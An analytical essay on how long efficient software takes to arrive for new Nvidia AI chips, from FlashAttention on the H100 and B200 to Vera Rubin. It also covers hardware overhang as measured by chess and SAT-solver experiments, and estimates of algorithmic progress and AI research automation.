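Hooker says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. In her account, neural networks lost for decades because ordinary processors handled instructions one at a time and spent too long moving data to and from memory. The popular AI languages, LISP and Prolog, suited rule-based programs. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but without a consumer market they couldn't afford to keep improving them. Graphics processors had one because people bought them to play games.

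A comparison of two experiments partly supports Hooker. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors. But Hooker overstates her case when she writes that training deep networks on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible", since Google had done it. Graphics processors made it affordable for researchers without that many cores, which is close to Moravec's argument that AI progress depended on the computers researchers could get.

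Hardware alone doesn't explain the delay between 2004 and 2012. The chips improved during that time, but CUDA also made them easier to program, and ImageNet supplied a large collection of labelled photographs to learn from. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The AlexNet case supports a weaker claim than hers: unsuitable hardware can hold back a good idea for decades, but the idea needs more than suitable hardware to succeed.

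*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies to Hooker that researchers can also influence the hardware, and advises them to write algorithms for new machines before the machines are widely available. Chip makers have since built their AI chips around matrix multiplication, which has helped the kind of network that was already dominant. Hooker's example of a network at a disadvantage is the capsule network, an alternative design for vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. The lags in the rest of this section are therefore for software that the chips were designed to run.

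### What attention does, and why the H100 was hard to fill

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, belongs to its Ampere generation, the H100 to Hopper, and the B200 to Blackwell. Attention is a good operation for comparing these chips because almost every language model uses it and programmers have published its speed on each one.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The program combines each query with every key in the way that matrix multiplication combines a row with a column. The result is a score, and a higher score gives that token's value more weight in the output. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, the calculation is

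*S* = α*QK*ᵀ,  *P* = softmax(*S*),  *O* = *PV*

where α is a fixed scaling factor. Softmax turns each row of scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.

A text of 16,000 tokens has 256 million token pairs to score, and a text twice as long has four times as many. A simple program writes all these scores to the chip's main memory and reads them back, which is slow. Tri Dao and colleagues published a free program in 2022, called FlashAttention, that avoids this by working through the matrices in blocks small enough to fit in the memory on the chip itself. It keeps a running total for the softmax and corrects earlier results after each block.

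On the H100, the second version of FlashAttention reached 35% of the chip's peak speed, while well-tuned matrix multiplication reached 80–90%. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) give two reasons in *FlashAttention-3*. The program still used the A100's instructions for the matrix units, and it ran its steps largely one after another, although the H100 has separate units for fetching data, multiplying matrices and calculating exponentials.

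The H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. If each query, key and value contains 128 numbers, every attention score requires 512 matrix operations and one exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the matrix operations. A program that doesn't run the two at the same time therefore leaves the matrix units idle for at least a third of the time.

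FlashAttention-3 makes the steps overlap. Some groups of threads only fetch data while others only calculate. Two calculating groups take turns, so one does its exponentials while the other uses the matrix units. Each group also starts multiplying the next block before it has finished the softmax for the current one. In one test, the full program ran at 661 trillion operations per second. The speed fell to 582 trillion without the overlap inside each group, and to 570 trillion without separate threads for fetching. The program's best speed was 740 trillion, or 75% of the chip's peak.

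Shah and colleagues published these results in July 2024. Nvidia had unveiled the H100 in March 2022, according to Fierce Network's *Software tweaks are Nvidia's secret AI sauce*. In *NVIDIA Clean Sweeps MLPerf AI Benchmarks With Hopper H100 GPU*, Wccftech expected the chip to become available later that year. Counting from late 2022, efficient attention on the H100 took about 20 months to arrive.

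The delay was at most twenty months for people who used other software. Nvidia's own library, cuDNN, already used the H100's new instructions, although FlashAttention-3 was faster on texts of 1,000 tokens or more. The twenty-month figure also comes from a team with good connections to Nvidia. Two of the six people who wrote the FlashAttention-3 paper worked there, and the team thanked other Nvidia engineers for helping them understand how to program the chip.

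### Blackwell breaks the old code

FlashAttention-2 ran slowly on the H100, but FlashAttention-3 didn't run at all on Blackwell data-centre chips. *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*, a post from the widely used AI library PyTorch, explains that Nvidia had replaced the H100's matrix instructions with new ones that keep their results in a different memory.

Nvidia's cuDNN supported attention on the new Blackwell chips early on, but outsiders could move quickly too. In March 2025, Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford group, released attention code that ran at close to cuDNN's speed on the B200 after a few weeks of work with Blackwell chips. The group had already written ThunderKittens, a toolkit for handling data in blocks, which fitted the chip's new features well.

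A year later, in March 2026, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, reported 1,613 trillion operations per second on a B200, or 71% of its peak. This was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN. The work was more than a translation of the old program, because Nvidia had improved some parts of the chip much more than others:

| Each processing block of the chip | H100 | B200 |
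|---|---|---|
| Matrix operations per clock tick | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Exponentials per clock tick | 16 | 16 |
| Bytes read from shared memory per clock tick | 128 | 128 |
| Ticks to do the matrix work for 128 × 128 scores | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Ticks to do the exponentials for the same scores | 1,024 | 1,024 |

On the B200, calculating the exponentials takes as long as the matrix work. A program that did one and then the other would leave the matrix units idle half the time, compared with a third of the time on the H100.

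FlashAttention-4 calculates some of the exponentials on other parts of the chip. It rewrites each one as a power of 2 and splits the exponent into a whole number and a fraction. For example, 2 to the power 3.25 is 8 × 2 to the power 0.25, or about 9.5. Computers store numbers in binary, so multiplying by 8 only requires changing a few bits. A short polynomial approximates the remaining factor well, using the ordinary multiplication units. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times that of the exponential unit, but this hardly matters because rounding the result to 16 bits introduces a much larger error. The program calculates only 10–25% of the exponentials this way, since the method takes up scarce registers. It also skips most of the softmax corrections, making one only when the running maximum has risen enough to matter.

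Nvidia later eased the bottleneck with the B300, a revised Blackwell chip that calculates exponentials twice as fast as the B200. Programmers are still finding improvements for the B200 too. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes code that runs 7.3% faster on average than FlashAttention-4 on that chip, although it is slightly slower for one of the four kinds of calculation tested.

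These figures are for standard forms of attention. Researchers can describe a variant in a few lines of Python with PyTorch's FlexAttention, which generates the kernel. On the H100, FlexAttention first ran at about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed, but this later fell to about 60% because experts improved the hand-written FlashAttention-3 faster. PyTorch describes the gap between FlexAttention and the best code on Blackwell as "a chasm". PyTorch's engineers closed much of this gap by having FlexAttention generate code for FlashAttention-4. This made standard attention 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast in the forward pass, which computes the model's output. Researchers with unusual designs therefore had to wait for someone else's kernel before they had efficient software.

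Code that runs efficiently on one chip may not run efficiently on another of the same generation. *MpFA* (2026) notes that attention kernels for Nvidia's consumer Blackwell cards can't make full use of the data-centre versions, which move data between their parts differently.

### Numbers with fewer bits

Some of each generation's extra speed is available only to programs that use less precise numbers. The H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In E4M3, a common 8-bit format, the values between 1 and 2 are 0.125 apart, so 1.3 is rounded to 1.25. Rounding like this is acceptable in many parts of a neural network, but a few unusually large values can cause serious errors. This is because programmers have to scale all the numbers to fit the format's range, and a scale that fits the large values can round small ones to zero.

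The 8-bit version of FlashAttention-3 deals with this partly by giving each block of numbers its own scale. It also multiplies the queries and keys by a random matrix *M* chosen so that *MM*ᵀ is the identity matrix. The matrix spreads the large values over many entries, and it cancels out when the program multiplies queries by keys. In a test with artificial outliers, the two techniques together cut the error by a factor of 2.6, and almost all the reduction came from the random matrix. The remaining error was nearly 50 times that of the 16-bit version. The 8-bit version ran at close to 1.2 quadrillion operations per second, about 60% of the H100's 8-bit peak.

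Training is riskier than inference (running a finished model), because small errors can build up as the program repeatedly adjusts the weights. In July 2024, Shah and colleagues still listed the effect of low-precision attention on large training runs as an open question. By September 2025, Nvidia's researchers were using 8-bit training as the baseline for judging a more extreme method. 8-bit training was therefore established, at least inside Nvidia, within three years of the H100's release.

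The more extreme method was 4-bit training, which Blackwell chips support. Four bits allow only 16 different patterns, so Nvidia's format, NVFP4, gives each group of 16 numbers its own scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a language model with 12 billion weights that Nvidia trained in this format on 10 trillion tokens. Its error stayed close to that of an 8-bit version, with a small gap late in training. It did about as well on most tests but slightly worse at coding. Keeping a small part of the training at higher precision brought the error closer to the 8-bit result.

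Nvidia therefore had a working demonstration about six months after Hazy Research released its first Blackwell kernels. Wider use will take longer to establish. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares recipes only on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs. The attention step needed separate work, and *FLAMIA* (2026) did not release code for training with 4-bit and 8-bit attention on the B200 and B300 until November 2026.

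Running models in 4 bits is easier than training them that way, but it also had problems. Nvidia used 4-bit arithmetic in Blackwell's first inference benchmarks, before it had published any training results for the chip. But Nvidia's *vLLM Release 26.07*, release notes from mid-2026, lists a change that prevented crashes and ensured correct output when some of the company's own 4-bit models ran on Blackwell. For other 4-bit models of the same type, Nvidia told some customers to choose the right kernels by hand.

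### What software added to unchanged chips

MLPerf, a set of standard AI tests run by the industry group MLCommons, times whole tasks, such as training a model to a required accuracy, rather than single operations like attention. Companies enter the same chips in successive rounds, each time with newer software.

All the gains in the table are Nvidia's own figures. It published two of them in its own posts, including *Peak Training*. The others appeared in Fierce Network, Futurum Group's *NVIDIA H100 is Again Impressive on MLPerf AI Test Benchmarks* and two Wccftech articles, the later of which is *NVIDIA Hopper H100 & L4 Ada GPUs Achieve Record-Breaking Performance*.

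| Chip | Task | Gain from software | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Inference | 6× | About 2 years from July 2020 | Wccftech |
| A100 | Training | 2.5× | About 2½ years from 2020 | Futurum Group |
| H100 | Inference, best case | 1.54× | 6 months | Wccftech |
| H100 | Inference, medical images | 1.31× | 6 months | Wccftech |
| H100 | Inference, language (BERT) | 1.12× | 6 months | Wccftech |
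| H100 | Training on one machine, best case | 1.17× | 6 months | Nvidia |
| H100 | Training on 512 chips | 1.27× | 1 year | Fierce Network |
| H100 | Training a model the size of GPT-3, per chip | 1.3× | From the test's introduction to Blackwell's first training results | Nvidia |

With the software available in 2020, the A100 trained models at about 40% of the speed it reached two and a half years later. The H100's initial training speed was 79% of what it reached after a year. Training speed rose by about 44% a year on the A100 and 27% on the H100, so the H100's early software was probably closer to its limit. Most of the H100's gain also seems to have come early, since the total had barely risen by the time Blackwell appeared, if the last two rows refer to the same test.

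A new chip can look better than it is when it is compared with an older chip running old software. According to Nvidia, the H100 in its first training results was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 in its first results, but only up to 2.6 times as fast as the A100 with its latest software. If both figures come from the same test, better software made the A100 about 2.6 times as fast, which is as large a gain as switching to the H100 provided.

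The H100 also ran well below its peak speed in a full training run. After a round in which software made training about 10% faster, Nvidia reported 797 trillion operations per second per chip, about 40% of the H100's 8-bit peak. Whole programs run well below the speed of the best single kernels because they spend time on communication and on operations that the matrix units can't do.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to publicise its largest gains, and its engineers tune their programs for these tests, so ordinary users may see smaller gains. The gains also vary a lot from task to task. Training for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, became up to 80% faster in a single round on systems of the same size, according to Nvidia's *Scaling to New Heights*. VentureBeat reports that some tests in that year's results ran almost twice as fast as about six months earlier, but that speedup reflects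 both new hardware and better software.

### Vera Rubin

The launch of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, involved more co-development. The main product, the NVL72, is a rack of 72 Rubin graphics processors and 36 Vera processors. Nvidia presented it in January 2026 as part of a yearly series of new machines and claimed "extreme codesign" across six chips, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia kicks off next-generation AI with Rubin* (2026). By the start of March, selected customers had samples and could begin adapting their software, according to TechRadar's *The new Nvidia age has begun*. Nvidia (2026) announced on 31 May that it was moving to full production. At about that time, Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the system and that other customers would get theirs in the autumn.

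Nvidia's Vera Rubin machines began shipping in August. By 1 October customers could use them through CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips (Patrizio, 2026, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*). Eight days later vLLM (2026), the project that makes a popular free program for running language models, announced that the program worked on Vera Rubin. Its kernels for Blackwell were compatible with the new chip, so it could support models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others from the first day. It already had attention and matrix kernels tuned for Rubin, and its programmers expected further gains. Nvidia wrote the announcement with three other groups.

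According to the post, Vera Rubin's output per chip is 7.8 times that of the GB200, a Blackwell system, at the same response speed. Output increased more than any of the hardware figures the post lists, including peak 4-bit speed (5 times) and memory bandwidth (about 2.4 times). This may be partly because a faster chip can serve more users at once before responses become too slow.

A later comparison is more extreme. In November Nvidia (2026) published provisional MLPerf results for Kimi K3, a large language model, which MLCommons had yet to verify. Vera Rubin produced 41,414 tokens per second using 101 kilowatts, while the GB300, based on the B300, produced 2,210 using 60 kilowatts, so Vera Rubin produced 11 times as much per kilowatt. But Vera Rubin handled 1,024 requests at once and the GB300 only 48, both at a little over 50 tokens per second for each user. The ratio depends heavily on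 the response speed chosen, and on the software for reusing earlier results and sharing out requests. Like Frontier's speed-up targets, it also does not measure what share of the machine's peak the programs reach.

A customer who runs the whole rack needs more than working kernels. In a guide to preparing Kubernetes, which distributes programs across many computers, for new chips such as Vera Rubin, Nvidia (2026) calls the process "complex and error-prone". The drivers, networking and scheduling software have to work together, and a fault in one can stop everything.

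### Has the lag shortened?

For attention, the dates suggest that it has:

| Chip | When outside programmers had it | Existing attention code | Open-source attention above 70% of peak | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Late 2022 | Ran at 35% of peak | July 2024 | About 20 months |
| B200 | By March 2025 | FlashAttention-3 did not run | March 2026 | About a year |
| Vera Rubin | Samples by March 2026; cloud rental by October | Blackwell kernels ran immediately | Not yet known | Not yet known |

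The drop from 20 months to about a year is based on two cases with imprecise dates. Some customers may have had Blackwell chips well before March 2025, which would make the Blackwell lag longer, and a usable version of FlashAttention-4 may have existed before the paper, which would make it shorter. The time to working software was zero for the H100, longer for programs that relied on FlashAttention-3 when Blackwell arrived, and zero again for Vera Rubin, so it didn't shrink steadily.

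Resemblance between chips explains that pattern best. Nvidia had more money and better tools when it released Blackwell than when it released the H100, but the old attention code still failed, because the matrix instructions had changed. With Rubin they stayed compatible, and the code ran. (Programs for AMD's or Huawei's chips can't count on this inheritance from Nvidia's earlier generations.)

Better tools probably helped with efficiency. The FlashAttention-4 team wrote its kernels in CuTe-DSL, an Nvidia system based on Python, and could compile one in 2.5 seconds or less, compared with about 50 seconds for FlashAttention-3. That saves hours for a programmer who tests hundreds of variants. The team also reused ideas from FlashAttention-3, such as letting two groups of threads alternate. Expertise was still necessary, as FlexAttention's users found when their automatically generated kernels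 fell behind.

Money has mattered most at the start of a generation, when Nvidia can pay its own specialists to write kernels and decide who gets early machines. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of AI-written kernels, offers some indirect evidence. Among the existing attention programs it used for comparison, Nvidia's cuDNN was fastest in 92 of 124 cases on Blackwell, but in only 54 of 182 on the older Hopper chips. The two sets of cases differ, so the comparison may not be fair, but the results fit a pattern in which Nvidia leads on new chips and outsiders catch up later.

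A one-year lag is also long when a company releases a new generation of chips every year. The FlashAttention-4 paper appeared within a few weeks of the first Rubin samples. If Rubin had changed its matrix instructions as Blackwell did, much of that work would soon have needed replacing. Rubin's compatibility with Blackwell preserved the work, but some retuning is still needed. Rubin calculates exponentials two to four times as fast as the GB200, so the polynomial that FlashAttention-4 used to speed them up on Blackwell may no longer be worth the registers it uses.

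## How much unused power do existing computers hold for better software?

Hardware overhang is the extra performance that better software could get from existing computers. It includes the gains from using parts of the computer that programs leave idle, and from avoiding calculations that a better method wouldn't need. Tuning mostly removes idle time, so its gains are limited. Nvidia's training runs on the H100 already reached about 40% of peak, so doing the same calculations without any idle time would make them only 2.5 times as fast. Better methods don't have this limit.

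Nobody can directly measure the unused power in today's computers, because that would require the better software. If a current program running on an old computer does far more than the programs of the time could, the old computer had unused power. Running an old program on a new computer shows how much of the progress since then came from hardware alone. Judged by current chess programs, a personal computer from 1994 had enough power to play as well as the world champion. It is less clear whether anyone could have written such a program in 1994, or whether other kinds of software have as much to gain.

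### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

Chess suits this test because players have numerical ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, the user hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still play chess as well as Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,850 when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips, though Clemmensen had put the number of chips at 256. hippke used Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, for the comparison.

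A chess program chooses a move by examining positions that could follow, and a slower computer examines fewer of them in the same time, so he could test the effect of slower hardware without an old computer. He simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish played slower versions of itself and some older programs, and worked out a rating for each number of positions searched. He then used published speed tests of old processors to convert those numbers into MIPS, and the MIPS into the year when an ordinary computer could run that fast.

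The chess program Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400 at 2019 computer speeds (roughly 100,000 MIPS). Its rating fell to Kasparov's 2,850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, was fast enough for that, at 70 MIPS. Moravec had rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, more than 40,000 times the speed of the 486.

Extra speed adds fewer rating points when a program is already fast. For Houdini 3, another chess program, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, while going from 2 million to 4 million added only 79. This is why Stockfish could lose more than 99.9% of its speed and still match a world champion.

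The overhang is smaller when Stockfish 8 is compared with other programs for personal computers. For each rating, hippke compared the year when the best programs of the day reached it with the year when computers became fast enough for Stockfish 8 to reach it. The largest gap was slightly over ten years. He also expressed the gap in computing power, with Stockfish needing 100 to 1,000 times less. The two figures agree if computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months.

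He estimated that the dates could be wrong by up to two years and the speeds by perhaps 20%, which matters little for a gap this large. He also gave the program the same amount of memory throughout, although few computers of the 486 era had that much. The gap narrowed on even older machines, because a very slow computer can't do much with any method. He predicted from these results that future software would get 100 to 1,000 times more out of today's hardware. One game is limited evidence for such a large conclusion, and he wanted the test repeated on other problems.

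Neural networks fit the pattern less well. Leela Chess Zero, a program that judges positions with a neural network, would reach about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only about half that computing power to do the same. Leela also lost strength faster as the machine got slower. Neural networks run much better on graphics processors than on old desktop processors, and a large one may not fit in an old computer's memory. If advanced AI needs a particular kind of chip, computers without it add nothing to the overhang.

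### An old chess program on a new computer

A year later hippke tried the reverse test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He first chose Fritz, a well-regarded program in 1997, but versions from before 2001 didn't support the interface that modern testing tools use. He instead used Rebel 6, from a series that was among the strongest between 1980 and 2005. Rebel lost all 1,000 games it played against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Better hardware had not closed the gap, but the test couldn't measure how wide the gap was, because a program that loses every game could be 1,000 rating points behind or 2,000.

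He therefore compared two versions of Stockfish, one from 2013 and one from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became only about 8 times as fast at running Stockfish. Software progress was worth five doublings of speed, compared with three from hardware. At that rate of hardware progress, a player with the 2013 program would have had to wait more than 13 years for a computer fast enough to match the 2021 program.

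The old version gained 189 points when given 8 times as much computing power. That was half of the 379-point gap in an independent rating list, but only 30% of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers found by playing versions against each other. hippke therefore attributed 30–50% of the progress to hardware and the rest to software. He tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less, so the split could differ in tournament play.

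### Logic solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran both tests on a different kind of program and used a real old computer. A SAT solver tries to set each variable in a list to true or false so that a set of conditions all hold. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many for the solver to try them all. Older solvers guess values one at a time and go back when they reach a contradiction. In the late 1990s a better method took over, in which the solver also works out which guesses caused the contradiction and adds a condition that rules out that combination.

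The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one an Intel Xeon bought in 2019. Three solvers dated from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. Each had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. On average, they solved these shares:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26% | 40% |
| New solvers | 47% | 96% |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new computer, but the two combinations tie at 124 of 200 if one counts every problem that at least one of the three solvers could handle. Fichte and colleagues concluded that software had contributed at least as much as hardware. Their test may undervalue the software, because even the three old solvers already learned from contradictions. Solvers without that method did so badly that the researchers left them out. But the test also undervalues the 2019 hardware,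 because it used only one core.

More important for the overhang, the table also shows that new software added 21 percentage points on the old computer but 56 on the new one. Much of what programmers achieved in those twenty years was therefore of little use on a 1999 machine. The clearest case is MapleSat, the winner of a 2019 competition. It solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where its two modern rivals solved more. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its programmers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

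Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears in a set of solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote without special hardware tricks. When the same program simplified the problems first, his solver that learns from contradictions solved 27 more problems than his older-style one on the 1999 computer and 59 more on the 2019 computer. The newer method itself seems to benefit more from a fast machine. But these counts are a crude measure, since the gain depends on how many of the 200 problems happened to be slightly too hard to solve on the older computer.

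Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes the same weakness in tests of image recognition. An early program can reach an easy target with a little more computing power but might need almost any amount to reach a hard one, so the choice of target affects whether software looks unimportant or seems to explain nearly everything.

Chess and logic solving may also be unusually favourable examples. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) summarises a 2013 review by Katja Grace, who found that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware in chess, Go, logic solving and several other fields. Grace called these figures optimistic, partly because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast. A broader survey, cited in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*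 (2025), found that close to half of all classes of algorithm had barely improved in several decades, even for very large problems. Some of these may already be as good as they can be, in which case the only overhang for those tasks is what tuning can recover.

### Could anyone have used the software earlier?

The chess and logic experiments show what old machines could run, but they don't show whether programmers at the time could have written it. A comment on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever algorithms would never have appeared if computing had stayed as expensive as it was, because researchers find them by trial and error and each trial takes computing time. Chess supports this. hippke estimated that measuring the gap between Rebel and Stockfish properly would take 15 days on one core, or a day on sixteen. A programmer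 in 1994 who wanted to compare dozens of small changes had far less computing power than sixteen modern cores provide. Hanson gave the same reason for expecting algorithms to improve in step with hardware.

A separate objection is that a better algorithm may be of little use on a small machine, even if someone discovers it early. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier analysis had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions had produced that reduction.

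Researchers trained small networks with up to 29 million weights, removed later improvements, and measured how much more computing the networks then needed to reach the same error. For the smallest networks, the tested improvements together reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better training data, raised the total to 76. This left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

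Their explanation comes from the experiment that Epoch AI's essay discusses, in which the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with the size of the training run. For both networks, the part of the error that training can remove falls roughly as a power of the computing used, *C*. Suppose it falls as *C*^(−α) for the old network and *C*^(−β) for the new one, where β is larger. The number of times more computing the old network needs to match the new one is then proportional to

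*C*^(β/α − 1)

If β is 25% larger than α, every hundredfold increase in computing makes the new network's advantage 3.2 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues' results, extended to the largest 2023 training runs in their trend, gave a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. The switch to an early form of transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between network size and the amount of training data accounted for a factor of 3.7. The many other improvements together contributed a factor of only 2.6.

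If these figures are right, a researcher who used today's methods on a small computer from 2012 would gain a factor of tens, not thousands. But the 3,360 figure depends on extending the trend far beyond the experiments. The LSTM may also look worse than it should, because researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs.

The same finding implies that a large modern machine could have a larger overhang than an old one. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2023, it would have made that year's computers hundreds of times as effective, whereas the much smaller computers of 2017 gained less than 100-fold. Results from old machines may therefore understate how much a new kind of algorithm could do on today's machines.

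### How fast AI training gets cheaper

Estimates of current progress measure how much less computation developers need each year to train a system of the same ability. If that amount fell tenfold in a year, chips that had needed a year to train a system could then train an equally good one in about five weeks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 results from 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's ability *A* depends on its training computation *F* as

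*A* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *b* stands for the quality of the software. They estimated *k* from families of models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The answer depends heavily on *k*. One of Meta's families gave a yearly gain of 4 times, and another gave 20 times. The formula also assumes that better software helps small and large training runs equally, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say they had too little data to test it.

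A higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the smallest amount of computing power used to train a model to each level of ability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

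| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023, for large training runs | 2.1× | Not given |
| Earlier analysis for 2012–2023, as Epoch AI reports it | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best software | 9× | 3–40× |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI, median of ability levels | 16× | 2–30,000× across levels |
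| MIRI, author's expectation for the next year | 20× | 2–200× |

The 30,000 figure comes from a single level with few models. Readers of the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, cited such results as a sign that the method was unreliable. They also pointed out that developers increasingly train models to do well on these tests, and that the training figures leave out the extra calculation newer models often do when answering a question. The main critic still forecast a gain of about 13 times over the following year at one level.

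Most of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure is for catching up, meaning how little computing a developer needs to reproduce an ability that someone else has already achieved. Developers often do this by training a small model on the output of a large one. An early example was DistilBERT, which according to Epoch AI kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with only 3% of the computing used to train the larger model. Nobody could have trained DistilBERT this way before the larger model existed. The higher figures in the table therefore don't measure what existing chips could do beyond the current state of the art.

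### When the software comes late

In October 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, who both study the long-term future of AI, gave a talk on how an overhang would affect the arrival of human-level AI. Sandberg explained their reasoning the next day in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*.

Suppose first that hardware is the obstacle, so researchers know how to write a human-level AI and only need a big enough computer. They will build the first one as soon as they can afford to, on one of the largest computers in the world. That will leave no computing power for a second copy, so the AI's influence can grow only as fast as people build more hardware.

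Now suppose the obstacle is a missing idea. Hardware passes the necessary level and keeps improving for years while researchers search. When they succeed, they can run many copies of the AI at once, or one copy very fast. If computing power doubles every 18 months and the search lasts ten years past that point, a machine could run about 100 copies instead of one. If the AI can do AI research, progress could be sudden. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that someone pessimistic about software should expect human-level AI to come late and abruptly, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but gradual arrival.

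They thought software was the more likely obstacle. Since 1970, computing power had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. They believed AI depended on rare insights and on experiments that had to be done one after another.

Modern AI doesn't fit the first half of the argument, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Forethought estimates that a company with enough chips to train a leading model could afterwards use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies. Even an AI that arrived the moment hardware allowed it would then have plenty of room to multiply. (The copies might be less useful than the number suggests. If each had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts.)

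The second half depends on the assumption that the software arrives all at once. In chess, the software that could have used the power of a 1994 desktop arrived through a long series of small improvements, with no sudden jump at the end. Grace also found fairly smooth progress in most of the fields she reviewed. A late but gradual arrival therefore makes sense if AI improves in that way. It is less likely if progress depends on a few large inventions, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain in their reconstruction, measured in doublings, to the transformer alone.

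### Software research needs computers too

An overhang leads to rapid progress only if researchers can find the better software without more hardware. In Forethought's report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more artificial researchers, who would improve the software further, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

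The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in performance when the total research done so far doubles. Each new doubling of performance then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, with twice as many researchers to do it. The time it takes is therefore

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the previous doubling took. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Past research gives an *r* of about 1.4 for image recognition, but with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For chess programs the estimate is 0.8, so each doubling would take 19% longer than the last. For logic solvers it is 3.5, so each would take 39% less time.

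Fixed hardware could also hold back the research directly. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million artificial researchers would have to share the same chips. Training each new generation of AI might also take months. Eth and Davidson expect both problems to slow progress but not necessarily stop it, because more efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs.

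That answer works best if small experiments show which ideas are good. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. An algorithm might also do poorly in a small test but excel on a thousand times as much hardware, and a laboratory that could run only small tests would discard it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training. A sudden leap in algorithms would then achieve little until companies had built more hardware. This is the reverse of an overhang, because the better software would lack the hardware it needed.

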